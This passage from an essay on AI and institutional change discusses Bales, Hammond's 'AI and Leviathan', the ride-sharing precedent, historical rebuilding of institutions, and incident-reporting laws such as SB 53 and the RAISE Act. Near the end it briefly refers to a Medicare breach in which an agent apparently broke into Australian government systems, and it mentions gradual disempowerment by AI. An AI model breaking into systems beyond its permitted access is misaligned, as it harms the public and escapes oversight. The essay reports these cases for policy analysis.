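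Bales thinks people partly create the norms they live by, so they have to argue about them and come to accept the result as their own, and cannot just ask an expert or an AI for the right answer. This takes time they may not have. He doesn't think waiting avoids the problem, because if AI changes everything around an institution, what the institution does will change even if its rules stay the same. He therefore wants people to concentrate first on avoiding catastrophe and keeping power widely shared, so that they can settle the deeper questions slowly later.

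This is a sensible order of priorities, but the cases so far suggest that many problems don't require a new constitution. Dutch law already prohibited discrimination and Australian law already prohibited breaking into government systems, but officials, courts and companies failed to follow or enforce rules that almost everyone accepted. Bales's view fits the dispute over surveillance better, because there the old rules allow something that many people would reject if they were deciding today. Reopening basic norms is also risky while power is shifting, because those who have recently gained power will have more influence over the new norms.

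### Private bodies that take over from government

The economist Samuel Hammond expects slow governments to lose their functions before they can renegotiate anything. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that the shape of institutions depends on how hard it is to find information, make bargains and monitor people. He predicts that if AI makes these tasks easier for private companies while governments stay the same, people will turn to private courts, schools, security and safety ratings, and governments will either fragment or shrink to a few core tasks. In his example, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and drive commercial disputes into private arbitration.

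Hammond's main precedent is ride-sharing. Cities used to license taxis and control their quality. Apps such as Uber let passengers and drivers find and rate each other directly, and by his figures taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years. In his view, this moved control of the market from a public commission to private platforms.

New York's later regulations count against Hammond's argument. In 2018 the city limited the number of new ride-sharing vehicles, and its taxi commission set a minimum rate of pay for the apps' drivers. The platforms kept much of their control over prices and how trips are assigned, but the city regained part of its authority within a few years. The argument is more convincing where a government lacks knowledge rather than legal power. For example, much of the public evidence about AI capabilities now comes from private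 organisations like METR, although Britain has set up its own AI Security Institute to test models.

### Institutions that people rebuilt

New York's response was quick, but people have also rebuilt institutions after much larger shocks. Chicago's grain farmers eventually won their fight. In 1871 Illinois limited what elevator owners could charge and put grain inspection under state control, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the limits on charges. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast's work on England after 1688. Kings had often changed the terms of their loans after borrowing, so lenders charged them high interest. Once the crown needed Parliament's consent to change those terms, lenders trusted it more and the government could borrow at lower rates. That benefit to the government was part of the reason the new limit on royal power lasted.

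Organisations can survive the loss of their original purpose. Hartzog and Silbey mention the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio. After vaccines nearly eliminated the disease in the United States, the charity turned to preventing birth defects and premature birth.

Those who worry about speed can reply that these recoveries took time and depended on people who still had bargaining power. Chicago merchants had been grading grain for about fifteen years before Illinois took over inspection, and the farmers had votes and a crop the elevator owners needed. If AI leads to gradual disempowerment, the people who most want to rebuild an institution may have little to bargain with.

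However, lawmakers can avoid updating a law for every new model by setting a duty that stays the same as models improve. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires it within 72 hours. Both cover only serious incidents, so a case like the Medicare breach might fall outside them. But under a similar rule with a broader definition, Australia could have learned of the breach in June or July, however capable the agent was. Enforcing such a rule would still require officials who know enough to check what companies report and have the power to punish those that fail to report.
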